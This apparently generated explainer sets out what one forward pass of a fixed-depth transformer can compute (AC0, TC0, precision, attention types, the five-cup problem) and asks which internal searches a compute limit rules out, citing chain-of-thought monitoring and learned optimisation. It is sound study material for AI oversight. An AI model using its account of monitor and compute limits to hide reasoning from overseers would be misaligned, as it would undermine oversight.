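# Chain-of-thought expressivity of fixed-depth transformers, and what a limit on computation per answer rules out

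## Transformers as computing devices, and the classes used to measure them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, the programs that continue a text one piece at a time. Like any neural network, it is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The formula has a fixed number of layers, so a transformer runs the same number of layers in sequence for every piece of text it produces, however hard the problem posed by the text so far. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, has tools for working out what such a device can and cannot compute.

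The results bear on a design question, namely which kinds of internal search a limit on computation per answer rules out. Search here means generating candidate solutions or courses of action and choosing among them by some criterion. It is internal if it happens in the network's own arithmetic rather than in a program written around the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) described how training can produce a model that runs such a search even though no programmer intended one. It also noted in passing that the amount of search is limited because a trained model has only so much computing power.

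Designers who want a predictor that forecasts without planning have reason to ask what a limit on computation per answer rules out. So do people who read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that sufficiently hard tasks require a model to write out some of its reasoning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor of the first kind. Its safety argument rests mainly on how the training data separate claims from facts and on a training procedure that never rewards the effects of an answer, rather than on a compute limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for the same kind of system, restricts the system's "actions" to computing probabilities for answers, which limits the form of the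 output but not the computation behind it.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, the pieces into which software cuts a text. Tokens are single characters in the theory, but mostly fragments of words in practice. The input length, n, is the number of tokens in the input. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. It then works on all n vectors at once.

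Each layer turns n vectors into n new ones in two stages, attention and then a feed-forward block. Only attention moves information between positions. Each position computes a query q, a key k and a value v from its vector. The score between positions i and j is s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, m), where the sum runs over all positions m that i has access to. Position i then gets the average of the values v(j) under these weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Each stage adds its result to its input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and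 Sengupta, 2026) gives the full definitions.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. In a language model, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, and the last layer's vector at the last position determines the next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs another forward pass on the n + 1 tokens.

Within a pass, information can move up from one layer to the next, and attention can carry it to later positions along the way, but it cannot move down to a lower layer. If layer 20 computes a result at position 500, layer 21 can use it at that position and every later one. Layer 3 cannot use it at any position, because layer 3 takes its input from layer 2. Software that serves language models stores intermediate vectors from earlier positions, but this only avoids repeating computation. Layer 20's result at position 500 is still available only to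 the layers above it.

Information from a transformer's later layers can return to the first layer only through a generated token. Once the model appends a token, every layer can use the information it carries. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought, the intermediate tokens a model produces before its answer, as working memory. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) treats these tokens as links between successive passes, so that T tokens put the input through T passes in a row. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 entries carries at most 17 bits, far less than the vectors inside a large model, which hold thousands of numbers each.

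### Circuits, and why their growth matters

Theorists measure what a pass can do by translating it into a Boolean circuit, a wiring diagram without loops. Bits enter, gates combine them, and a final gate outputs yes or no. A NOT gate reverses its single input. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one of them is, and a majority gate if more than half of them are. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that depth measures the time a computation takes when every gate has its own processor, because gates that do not depend on each other then work simultaneously.

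The depth of a circuit can depend on how many inputs each gate accepts. A single AND gate with 1,024 inputs can check that 1,024 bits are all 1. With two-input gates, the same check takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 layers, with 512 gates in the first layer, 256 in the second, and so on down to one gate in the last.

A circuit can also be made shallower by adding gates, so a limit on depth rules out functions only when combined with a limit on size. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, a giant lookup table listing the correct output for every possible input gives a shallow circuit for any function. For 1,024 input bits, the table has 2^1,024 rows, roughly 10^308. The usual size limit is polynomial, meaning at most n^k gates (up to a constant factor) for n input bits and some fixed k.

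A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The theory concerns how the circuits' depth and size grow with n.

| Steps | n = 1,024 | n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (say 50) | 50 | 50 |
| log₂ n | 10 | 11 |
| n | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| n² | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

In the first two rows, the constant is five times the logarithm at n = 1,024, and log₂ n exceeds 50 only when n passes 2^50, about 10^15 tokens. A theorem that separates constant depth from logarithmic depth describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, and it may imply nothing about a prompt of ordinary length. Anyone applying such a theorem to a particular model also has to count actual steps.

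The theory allows unlimited n, although real models have a maximum input length. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024) argue that with a maximum length, every problem reduces to a finite list and many classes that the theory distinguishes become the same. They add that the maximum keeps rising, and give 128,000 tokens as a current figure; two years later, Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000. This argument justifies the method, but counting is still necessary.

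### From AC0 to NP

A complexity class is the set of all problems solvable with a given amount of resources. Eight classes matter here, and each class in the table contains the ones above it.

| Class | What suffices to solve its problems | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR take any number of inputs | Adding two long whole numbers |
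| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well | Whether more than half of the votes are yes |
| NC1 | Circuits of depth proportional to log n, with two-input gates | Whether, after a series of shuffles, five cups are all back in their starting places |
| L | A step-by-step procedure with memory proportional to log n, besides the input itself | Whether a route joins two places on a map of two-way streets |
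| NL | The same memory, plus the right to guess | The same question with one-way streets |
| NC | Circuits of polynomial size and depth (log n)^d for some fixed d | Pairing off dancers until no two people left over would accept each other |
| P | A step-by-step procedure that takes polynomial time | Whether a sentence obeys a grammar that comes with it |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Whether a delivery round can pass every stop exactly once |

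The cup problem shows what logarithmic depth makes possible. Following 1,024 shuffles one after another takes 1,024 steps. But two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, so one can combine all the shuffles in pairs at the same time, leaving 512. Repeating this gives one overall shuffle after ten rounds. The number of steps in the obvious method is therefore no evidence that a task needs depth.

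Logarithmic memory is just enough to hold a few place markers. Ten bits, for example, can identify any one of 1,024 street junctions. To decide whether a route exists between two junctions on one-way streets, a procedure that may guess needs to store only its current junction and a step counter. It guesses each next street and stops when it arrives or the counter runs out. It counts as solving the problem if some run of guesses succeeds exactly when a route exists. For NP, the procedure guesses a whole solution. Mathematicians call the delivery-round problem the Hamiltonian path problem. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) uses it to introduce NP: checking a proposed round is easy, but the time the best known algorithms take to find one grows exponentially with the number of stops.

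Polynomial-size majority circuits of depth (log n)^d make up the class TC^d. When d = 0, the depth is constant and the class is TC0. The union over all d is again NC. TC0 matters here because, under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, it contains everything that one forward pass can decide.

In symbols, the order of the table is

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ NC ⊆ P ⊆ NP.

The first sign stands for strict inclusion. TC0 provably contains problems that AC0 lacks, including majority and parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Nobody has proved any of the other six inclusions strict. Most researchers believe that they are, but even whether TC0 equals P is open, as Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026. If they were equal, constant depth would suffice for every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, and a depth limit of the usual kind would exclude very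 little.

Statements about open problems in this field now need a date, because on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a claimed proof that VP differs from VNP, the counterpart of P versus NP for polynomials and arithmetic. According to the Czech report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz), Anthropic's proof had passed machine checking, but a full review by independent mathematicians was not yet on record. Such a proof would not settle P versus NP or separate TC0 from P.

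### Complete problems and uniform families

Without proofs that classes are separate, theorists use complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. This makes it one of the hardest problems in the class, so if it also belongs to a smaller class, the rest do too. The cup problem is complete for NC1. If constant-depth majority circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. The claim that TC0 circuits cannot solve the cup problem is therefore conditional on TC0 and NC1 being different, which few doubt but nobody has proved. The table's examples for L, NL, P and NP are also complete for their classes, but NC has no known complete problem.

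The translation has to be weaker than the class in question. If it could take polynomial time, it could solve any problem in P and output a trivial instance with the same answer, so nearly every problem in P would count as complete. With weak enough translations, the complete problems of P are the ones that probably cannot be solved quickly in parallel. Unless NC equals P, even polynomially many processors cannot reduce their depth to a power of log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues single out one of these problems, planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step when outcomes are partly random.

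A further condition concerns how the circuits are produced. The definitions so far allow each input length to have its own circuit, unrelated to the others. Such non-uniform families can solve problems that no algorithm can, as Strobl and colleagues explain. For example, the question of whether computer program number n ever halts can be posed as a string of n ones. For each n the correct circuit is trivial, since it always outputs 1 or always outputs 0. A family of these circuits therefore answers the question for every program, even though no algorithm can determine which of the two circuits is correct for each n.

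A uniform family avoids this because one short program, running under a tight limit on time or memory, must be able to describe the circuit for any n. Uniformity suits transformers, because one set of weights handles inputs of every length. Some constructions in the literature let the weights, or even the number of weights, vary with n. Strobl and colleagues count these as stronger assumptions, because such a model would have to be retrained for each maximum length. The inclusions above hold for uniform families. A proof that non-uniform circuits cannot solve a problem is stronger than the same result for uniform circuits, because it rules out more circuits.

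### Depth, width and total work

"A limit on computation" can mean a limit on serial depth, parallel width or total work, and confusing them leads to errors in arguments about search. Serial depth is the number of steps that must run one after another. Parallel width is the number of operations that can run at the same time. Total work is the total number of operations, which is at most depth times width. Kolaitis and Sengupta identify a transformer's depth with its number of layers, and its width with the product of the vector length, the number of attention heads and the bits of precision. The number of positions multiplies the parallel work further.

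Adding 1,024 numbers two at a time takes 1,023 additions in any order. This total is the work, and the depth is the number of steps that have to run in sequence. Adding the numbers one by one to a running total has depth 1,023. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, has depth 10, because all the additions in a round can run at once, starting with 512 in the first.

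A limit on depth and a limit on total work can rule out different searches. Suppose one search tests 1,024 unrelated candidates, each in 50 steps, and keeps the best. Its total work is 51,200 steps plus 1,023 comparisons, but with enough width its depth is only 50 + 10 = 60. Suppose a second search follows a single line of play for 1,024 moves, one step per move, and each move depends on the last in a way that no regrouping can shorten. Its work and depth are both 1,024. A depth limit of 100 rules out only the second search, while a work limit of 10,000 rules out only the first. A designer who says only that the model has "little compute per answer" hasn't specified which limit applies, so either search could be the one ruled out.

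Common limits on a model affect depth, width and work differently. Fixing the number of layers limits the depth of one pass but not its width. Shortening the permitted input reduces width, and reduces work even more, because attention compares positions in pairs. With 1,024 tokens, and each position attending only to itself and earlier ones, every head in every layer computes 524,800 scores, all of which can be computed in parallel. A cap on generated tokens limits the number of sequential passes, so it limits both depth and work. A budget of total operations limits work directly and depth only loosely.

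Theory is also most useful for limits on depth. Lower bounds on total work are weak. Until recently, for general circuits and natural problems of the relevant kind, they were only linear. At n = 1,024 they excluded circuits of a few thousand gates, while a model with a billion weights in use performs more than a billion multiplications per token. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that complexity theorists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a slightly better bound in an OpenAI preprint of 24 November 2026. Under this bound, telling whether a list contains a duplicate takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Independent specialists had not yet confirmed it. Even if it is correct, a bound of this size would not show that a realistic budget of operations excludes any particular search.

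### Possible weights and trained weights

All of these classes measure expressivity, which is what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights. Training finds one set of weights, which may be far from the best. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity a prerequisite for trainability, and Kolaitis and Sengupta regard relating the formal results to real trained models as a central open challenge for the field.

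The gap affects impossibility and possibility theorems differently. If no setting of the weights lets a transformer solve a problem in one pass, then no trained transformer can do so either, provided it meets the theorem's assumptions, for instance about numerical precision. An impossibility theorem can therefore support a claim that a trained model lacks a certain search. If some setting does solve the problem, a particular trained model may contain the search, or a rule of thumb that gives the right answer on most inputs, or neither. A possibility theorem therefore removes only one reason for believing the search is absent, and experiments are needed to find out whether it is there.

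## How to bound what one forward pass can compute

Every longer computation by a transformer consists of forward passes, so assessing a compute limit starts with a single pass. One first fixes a mathematical model of the transformer, including details such as how many bits each number has, then translates the pass into a circuit and works out how the circuit's depth and size grow with the input length n. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the central result of this kind. It shows that if the number of layers is fixed and every number in the model has at most c log n bits, for some constant c, then majority circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce the pass, so the pass can solve only problems in TC0.

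Theorists usually treat a forward pass as answering a yes-or-no question about its input. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that next-token prediction fits the same framework, as a question with one possible answer for each token in the vocabulary. Any random sampling from the model's probabilities happens after the pass and adds nothing to the computation inside it.

### Three kinds of attention

The literature has three versions of the step that turns attention scores into weights. Under unique hard attention, each position puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, and a rule such as "take the leftmost" breaks ties. Under average hard attention, also called saturated attention, all positions that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. Softmax attention uses the exponential formula given earlier. It is the only one of the three in wide use, but theorists study the other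 two because they are easier to analyse.

Attention can count when it shares its weight among positions. If the eight input bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 all get the same score, average hard attention and softmax both give each bit a weight of 1/8, and the attending position receives the average, 5/8. A feed-forward block can then compare 5/8 with 1/2 to decide whether most of the bits are 1, all within one layer. Unique hard attention would return only one of the eight bits.

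Hahn proved early limits on hard attention in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). Two years later, Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that AC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with unique hard attention, whatever its precision. Precision doesn't matter because so few different vectors can occur. With one attention head, a position's new vector depends on only two old ones, its own and the one at the position it selected. With 1,024 positions and two possible tokens, there are at most 2^11 different vectors at the start, 2^22 after one layer and 2^44 after two. A circuit can therefore use 44-bit labels in place of the vectors, and it can find the highest score without majority gates.

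Attention that averages can compute majority, which is outside AC0, so the AC0 bound for unique hard attention cannot hold for it. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved the weaker bound of TC0 for average hard attention in *Saturated Transformers Are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2022). Experiments also suggest that unique hard attention is the wrong model for real systems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small softmax transformers on majority with inputs of 8 to 32 bits, and the models also solved it on longer inputs, in tests of up to 256 bits. The AC0 bound is therefore unsuitable for assessing actual language models.

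### How many bits each number has

With constant precision, attention can no longer count once inputs are long enough. For example, when ones are added up in a floating-point format with three significant bits, the total reaches 8 and stays there, because 9 needs four significant bits and rounds back to 8. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) relies on the general result that for every fixed format there is a number k such that, if values are summed from smallest to largest, copies of a value beyond the k-th leave the sum unchanged.

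Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that softmax transformers with constant precision stay within AC0. Their model rounds after every addition, which they consider more realistic than rounding once at the end. The running total has a fixed number of possible values, so the summation is a finite-state process. Some finite-state processes, such as tracking parity, are outside AC0, but rounded addition stays within it because it preserves order. If one total is no larger than another, it is still no larger after one adds the same amount to both and rounds. Repeating a step therefore cannot make the total alternate between values, which tracking parity requires.

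Logarithmic precision lifts this restriction. The number of bits per value now grows with the input length n, so a total can reach n, and a weight of 1/n does not round to zero. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), London and Kanade use the fact that when a position averages over polynomially many others, the sum can overflow at constant precision but is computed correctly at logarithmic precision. A number with c log n bits can also identify any position in the input (17 bits are enough for 131,072 positions), although it is too short to hold the whole input.

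Real models use fixed number formats, so strictly speaking the constant-precision bound applies to them. But their inputs may never be long enough to reach the point where a running count stops increasing. In 16-bit half precision, which has 11 significant bits, that point is 2,048. In the 32-bit format, which has 24, it is 16,777,216, far above the maximum input of 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. A model that sums in 32 bits can therefore count over its entire input range, and treating it as limited to AC0 would be misleading. TC0 is the safer assumption, and because it contains AC0, it still holds if the precision turns out to be lower.

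Allowing more than logarithmic precision changes little. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extends the TC0 bound to softmax transformers whose numbers have polynomially many bits, such as n². He also proves a version that makes no assumption about rounding and covers softmax transformers defined with exact real numbers, as long as their outputs for "yes" and "no" both stay at least 2^(−q(n)) away from zero, for some polynomial q. Chiang concedes that such precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result is still useful because it means nobody can dismiss the bound as an artifact of rounding.

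### Width, masking, normalisation and uniformity

Width is the number of components in each vector, and some models let it grow with n. Altabaa and colleagues warn that unlimited width can make a theory trivial, because the transformer could collect the whole input at one position and have the feed-forward block compute the answer. This problem arises in theories that let the block compute any function. A real feed-forward block is two matrix multiplications with a simple operation in between, which constant-depth circuits can perform even at polynomial width.

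Causal masking, which hides later positions from earlier ones, removes terms from the attention sum. A circuit for the unmasked model can omit the same terms, so the upper bounds also hold for language models. Masking can reduce what a model can compute, though. Masked transformers with unique hard attention and no position vectors recognise exactly the star-free languages, a proper subset of AC0. These languages can depend on the order of symbols but cannot require periodic counting, as parity does.

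Most real transformers include layer normalisation, which rescales a vector x to (x − mean) / √(variance + c), where c is a small constant, and then multiplies and shifts the result by trained numbers. If c = 0, the rescaling turns (0, ε) into (−1, 1) for every positive ε, so it enlarges an arbitrarily small difference to a fixed size. Chiang therefore requires c > 0, which is also standard in practice. Ahvonen and colleagues find that normalisation makes no difference in their setting of fixed floating-point formats without position vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta caution that in general it can change expressivity drastically, depending on how one models it.

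The early bounds were non-uniform. Strobl (2023) proved a uniform bound for average hard attention in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. For softmax attention with logarithmic precision, Merrill and Sabharwal first showed that a program with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any input length n. They then tightened this result in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022). According to Strobl and colleagues' summary, the proof shows that questions about single gates and their connections can be answered in roughly logarithmic time, a condition called DLOGTIME-uniformity. With a uniform bound, showing that a pass cannot solve some problem requires only the conjecture that uniform TC0 circuits cannot solve it, not the stronger conjecture about non-uniform circuits.

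For a fixed number of layers, the bounds are as follows.

| Attention | Bits per number | One pass lies within | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number (rational values) | AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Average hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 | Li and colleagues, among others |
| Average hard | Proportional to log n | TC0 | Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith; uniform version by Strobl |
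| Softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Average hard, without layer normalisation | No limit (exact rational arithmetic) | TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | TC0 | Chiang |

### From layers to gates

The proof for softmax with logarithmic precision uses two tools to replace each operation in a layer with a shallow circuit. The first is a lookup table. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so the circuit can have one AND gate for each. Each output bit has an OR gate that takes the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit should be 1. Including NOT gates on the input bits, the circuit has depth 3 and roughly n^c gates, whatever the function is. The second tool is a majority circuit of constant depth s that adds n numbers.

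Suppose n = 1,024, there is one attention head, and each position's vector takes 2 log₂ n = 20 bits in total. The circuit then computes the pass as follows.

1. **Input.** The starting vector at a position depends on the token and the position number. A lookup table produces it in depth 3.
2. **Scores and exponentials.** For each pair of positions i and j, exp s(i, j) depends on two vectors, or 40 bits. A table with 2^40 = n^4 rows gives the exponential directly, without separate circuits for the query, the key and their product. All pairs have their own tables, which work in parallel, so the depth is again 3.
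3. **Normalising sum.** For each i, an addition circuit of depth s computes Z(i) = Σ exp s(i, m).
4. **Division.** The weighted value exp s(i, j) · v(j) / Z(i) depends on three short items, 60 bits in all. A table with n^6 rows computes it in depth 3.
5. **Weighted average.** A second addition circuit sums these values over all j, in depth s.
6. **Feed-forward block.** The new vector at position i depends on the output of attention and the old vector. One more table of depth 3 covers the feed-forward block, the normalisation and the additions that carry the old vector along.

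Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and have a total depth of 9 + 2s. Stacking L layers gives a circuit of depth 3 + L(9 + 2s), which is Merrill and Sabharwal's formula. Neither L nor s depends on n, so the depth is constant. The division step uses the most gates, about n^6 for each of n² pairs, or about n^8 in total. For 1,024 tokens this is about 10^24 gates, which is far too many to build in hardware but still polynomial in n.

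The proof covers any feed-forward block and any scoring rule, as long as each reads a fixed number of short vectors, because a lookup table can compute any function of a short input.

### Adding n numbers with threshold gates

Only the two sums in each layer need majority gates. Their basic operation is counting ones, which uses threshold gates that output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A majority gate with added constant inputs can act as a threshold gate. For example, it can test for at least three ones among eight bits if it also receives four constant ones. It then has twelve inputs and outputs 1 when more than six are 1, which happens exactly when at least three of the original eight are.

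For the earlier bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, eight threshold gates work in parallel, each taking all eight bits as input. The kth gate tests whether at least k of the bits are 1. For each k from 1 to 7, an AND gate combines "at least k" with the negation of "at least k + 1" to test whether exactly k bits are 1. The eighth threshold gate already tests for exactly 8, because there are only eight bits.

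| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least k ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly k ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OR gates turn the second row into a binary number. The ones digit is 1 if the count is 1, 3, 5 or 7, the twos digit if it is 2, 3, 6 or 7, and the fours digit if it is 4, 5, 6 or 7. The eights digit is the test for exactly 8. Here the result is 0101, which is five. The circuit has depth 4 and uses 8 threshold gates, 7 NOT gates, 7 AND gates and 3 OR gates. For 1,024 bits, the same design uses 3,080 gates and still has depth 4.

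A circuit that counts bits can also add numbers if a bit in the twos place enters the count twice, a bit in the fours place four times, and so on. Long numbers would need too many copies, so a standard construction first cuts each number into blocks. With 1,024 numbers, the blocks are 10 binary places wide. Each number contributes at most 1,023 ones to a block's count, so the block's total is at most 1,047,552 and fits into 20 bits, the width of two blocks. The totals of the odd-numbered blocks therefore sit side by side without overlapping and form one long number. The totals of the even-numbered blocks form another, so the circuit now has only two numbers to add instead of 1,024.

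Adding two binary numbers does not require majority gates. A carry enters a place exactly when both numbers have a 1 in the same lower place and, at every place in between, at least one of them has a 1. AND and OR gates can check this for all places at the same time.

Floating-point numbers need one more step, because they consist of some leading digits and an exponent that sets how far to shift them. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each number into a whole number by carrying out the shift, add the whole numbers exactly, and cut the result back to its leading digits. With 10 bits for the exponent, the shift is at most about 1,000 places, so the whole numbers are little more than 1,000 bits long.

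This conversion fails for the longer numbers that Chiang allows, since an exponent with n bits can require a shift of about 2^n places. He instead groups the summands by magnitude, with wide gaps between groups, and adds each group exactly. The group with the largest total determines the rounded result, except in a rounding tie, when the sign of the next group decides which way to round. Lookup tables would also be too large, so he computes exponentials and square roots from the first terms of their Taylor series. The number of terms grows with the precision, but the circuit evaluates them all in parallel.

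### What TC0 contains

Merrill and Sabharwal call their bound strikingly weak compared with earlier proofs that transformers with infinite precision can run any program. The bound still allows a good deal of computation that people think of as long and sequential. Multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers means adding up to 1,024 shifted copies of one of them, which the addition circuit does in constant depth. Division and the product of n numbers are also in TC0, but this is harder to show, and Chiang relies on a 2002 proof by Hesse, Allender and Barrington.

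A circuit that can compare and count can also sort. To sort 1,024 items, it compares all 523,776 pairs at the same time and counts, for each item, how many others are smaller. That count gives the item's place in the sorted list, with ties broken by original position. A circuit can also use counting to check whether brackets balance. They balance if every prefix of the text has at least as many opening as closing brackets and the totals are equal, so the circuit counts the brackets in all n prefixes at the same time.

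One fixed transformer can carry out computations that its input describes. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that takes a majority circuit of depth d and an input to that circuit as its prompt, and returns the circuit's output. They set the weights by hand so that each pair of layers evaluates one level of gates.

TC0 is only an upper bound, and an ordinary transformer may well be unable to compute everything in it. Attention compares positions in pairs, so on an input of length n each layer does at most around n² operations in parallel, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n^10 gates. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) conjecture that, for this reason, transformers whose vectors hold only about log n bits cannot compute some functions in TC0. With enough blank padding tokens in the input, these transformers can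 compute everything in TC0.

### Which choices matter

For padded transformers, Svete and colleagues largely settle which details of the model an assessment has to get right. They assume that width times precision, the number of bits available at each position, grows at least in proportion to log n, since otherwise the model cannot tell its positions apart. Under that assumption, the complexity class depends on how depth grows and on whether precision is constant or grows with n. Softmax and average hard attention give the same class, as do masked and unmasked models, and neither extra width nor more than logarithmic precision enlarges it. For a fixed number of layers, uniformity only determines which uniform version of the class one gets.

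A padded model of constant width reaches all of TC0 if its numbers have about log n bits, but a model with constant precision stays within AC0 even if its vectors have n² components. Extra width therefore cannot make up for low precision, and the total number of bits per position is a poor guide to what a model can compute.

These upper bounds also apply to models without padding. Svete and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and warn that their upper bounds may fail for floating-point numbers. Their comparison also leaves out unique hard attention, which changes the class. To make softmax imitate average hard attention exactly, they adjust how sharply it favours high scores according to the input length, and it is unclear whether one set of weights could do this for every length. Altabaa and colleagues, who compare seven theories of what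 transformers can do, stress that changing a technical assumption can reverse a result. For a language model with softmax attention, the details to establish are the number of layers, whether that number depends on the input, and the precision.

### Where the bound stops holding

The depth formula 3 + L(9 + 2s) gives a constant only if L is constant. If a design adds or repeats layers as the input gets longer, the circuit gets deeper and the TC0 bound no longer follows. Chiang's exact arithmetic for average hard attention also depends on a fixed L. Each layer can multiply the length of the numbers by n, so after L layers they have on the order of n^L bits, which isn't polynomial if L grows with n. The bound also covers only one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a model that reads its own earlier output violates the assumptions.

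Growing precision weakens the bounds in stages. The AC0 bound for softmax no longer holds once precision grows with log n. Soon afterwards, the lookup tables in the proof of the TC0 bound become too large. With n = 1,024 and n bits per number, a table for a single number has 2^1,024 rows. Chiang replaces the tables with circuits that do the arithmetic, but then the feed-forward block can no longer be an arbitrary function. Beyond polynomial precision there is no general bound, since a single number could store more than a polynomial-size circuit can process. The early proofs that transformers can run any program assumed infinite precision and feed-forward blocks of unlimited power.

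The theorem is hard to apply to real models mainly because it relies on ever longer inputs. For a model with 80 layers and an addition circuit of depth 15, the formula gives a depth of 3 + 80 × 39 = 3,123. At 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17 and its square is 289, so the "constant" depth is larger than either. The theorem therefore does not rule out that this model can solve problems needing logarithmic depth at any input length used in practice. A large enough model can also solve short instances by memorising the answers, as Altabaa and colleagues note, although the table of answers doubles in size with each additional input bit.

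Even for long inputs, a problem being outside TC0 means only that the model cannot solve every instance correctly, and it may still solve most of them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the negative results often extend to approximate solutions, but only for problems where theorists have separately proved that approximation is hard. A designer who wants to rule out a search that works nine times out of ten needs one of these stronger results.

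## Problems that one forward pass cannot solve, and how firmly this is known

The TC0 bound rules out solving a problem in one pass only if the problem lies outside TC0, and nobody has proved that any problem in P does. Most published claims that a transformer cannot do some task in one pass therefore rely on a conjecture as well as the bound. For instance, the abstract of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) calls graph connectivity and the simulation of finite-state machines "provably unsolvable" for standard transformers, and the conjectures appear in a footnote. Some limits have been proved without a conjecture, but they cover narrower cases.

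### From a complete problem to a limit

If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide in one pass whether five shuffled cups are back in their starting places. By the TC0 bound, constant-depth majority circuits can decide anything such a transformer can decide in one pass. The cup problem is complete for NC1, so a transformer that solved it would imply that TC0 equals NC1.

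The same argument works for directed connectivity, which is complete for NL, and for evaluating a Boolean circuit, which is complete for P. Each claim assumes that TC0 differs from the class for which the problem is complete. Because TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ NL ⊆ P, proving that TC0 differs from NC1 would establish all three claims. But TC0 could equal NC1 and still differ from P, so the claim about circuit evaluation is the safest of the three and the claim about the cups is the least safe.

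### Five cups, worked by hand

Shuffle A moves the cup at place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Shuffle B moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Someone performs A, then B, then A backwards, then B backwards.

| Starting place | After A | After B | After A backwards | After B backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
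| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

No cup ends where it began, although every shuffle has been reversed once. Counting how often each shuffle occurs would give the wrong answer, because the order matters. A then B leaves the first cup at place 1, while B then A takes it to place 4. With only two cups, the only possible change is a swap, so the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. TC0 circuits can count, so they can solve the two-cup version.

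Each column depends on the one before it. Combining neighbouring shuffles reduces the four steps here to two rounds, but no one knows how to handle series of every length in a constant number of rounds.

The four-shuffle sequence also explains why the cup problem is complete for NC1, which David Barrington proved in the 1980s. Suppose someone performs A and its reversal only if a bit x is 1, and B and its reversal only if a bit y is 1. If both bits are 1, the cups end up as in the table. Otherwise any remaining shuffles cancel and the cups return to their places, so the sequence computes "x and y". When both bits are 1, the sequence moves all five cups in a single cycle, as A and B do, so after relabelling the places it can replace A or B in a longer sequence. A NOT gate needs only an extra fixed shuffle, which can be merged with a neighbouring one. A circuit with ten levels of two-input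 gates becomes at most 4^10 = 1,048,576 shuffles, which is n² for n = 1,024 and so still polynomial.

This works only with five or more cups. Order also matters with three or four, but nesting such sequences three deep always returns every cup to its starting position, and tracking the cups is in TC0. So the fact that order matters in a task does not by itself show that one pass cannot solve it.

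### Routes and circuits

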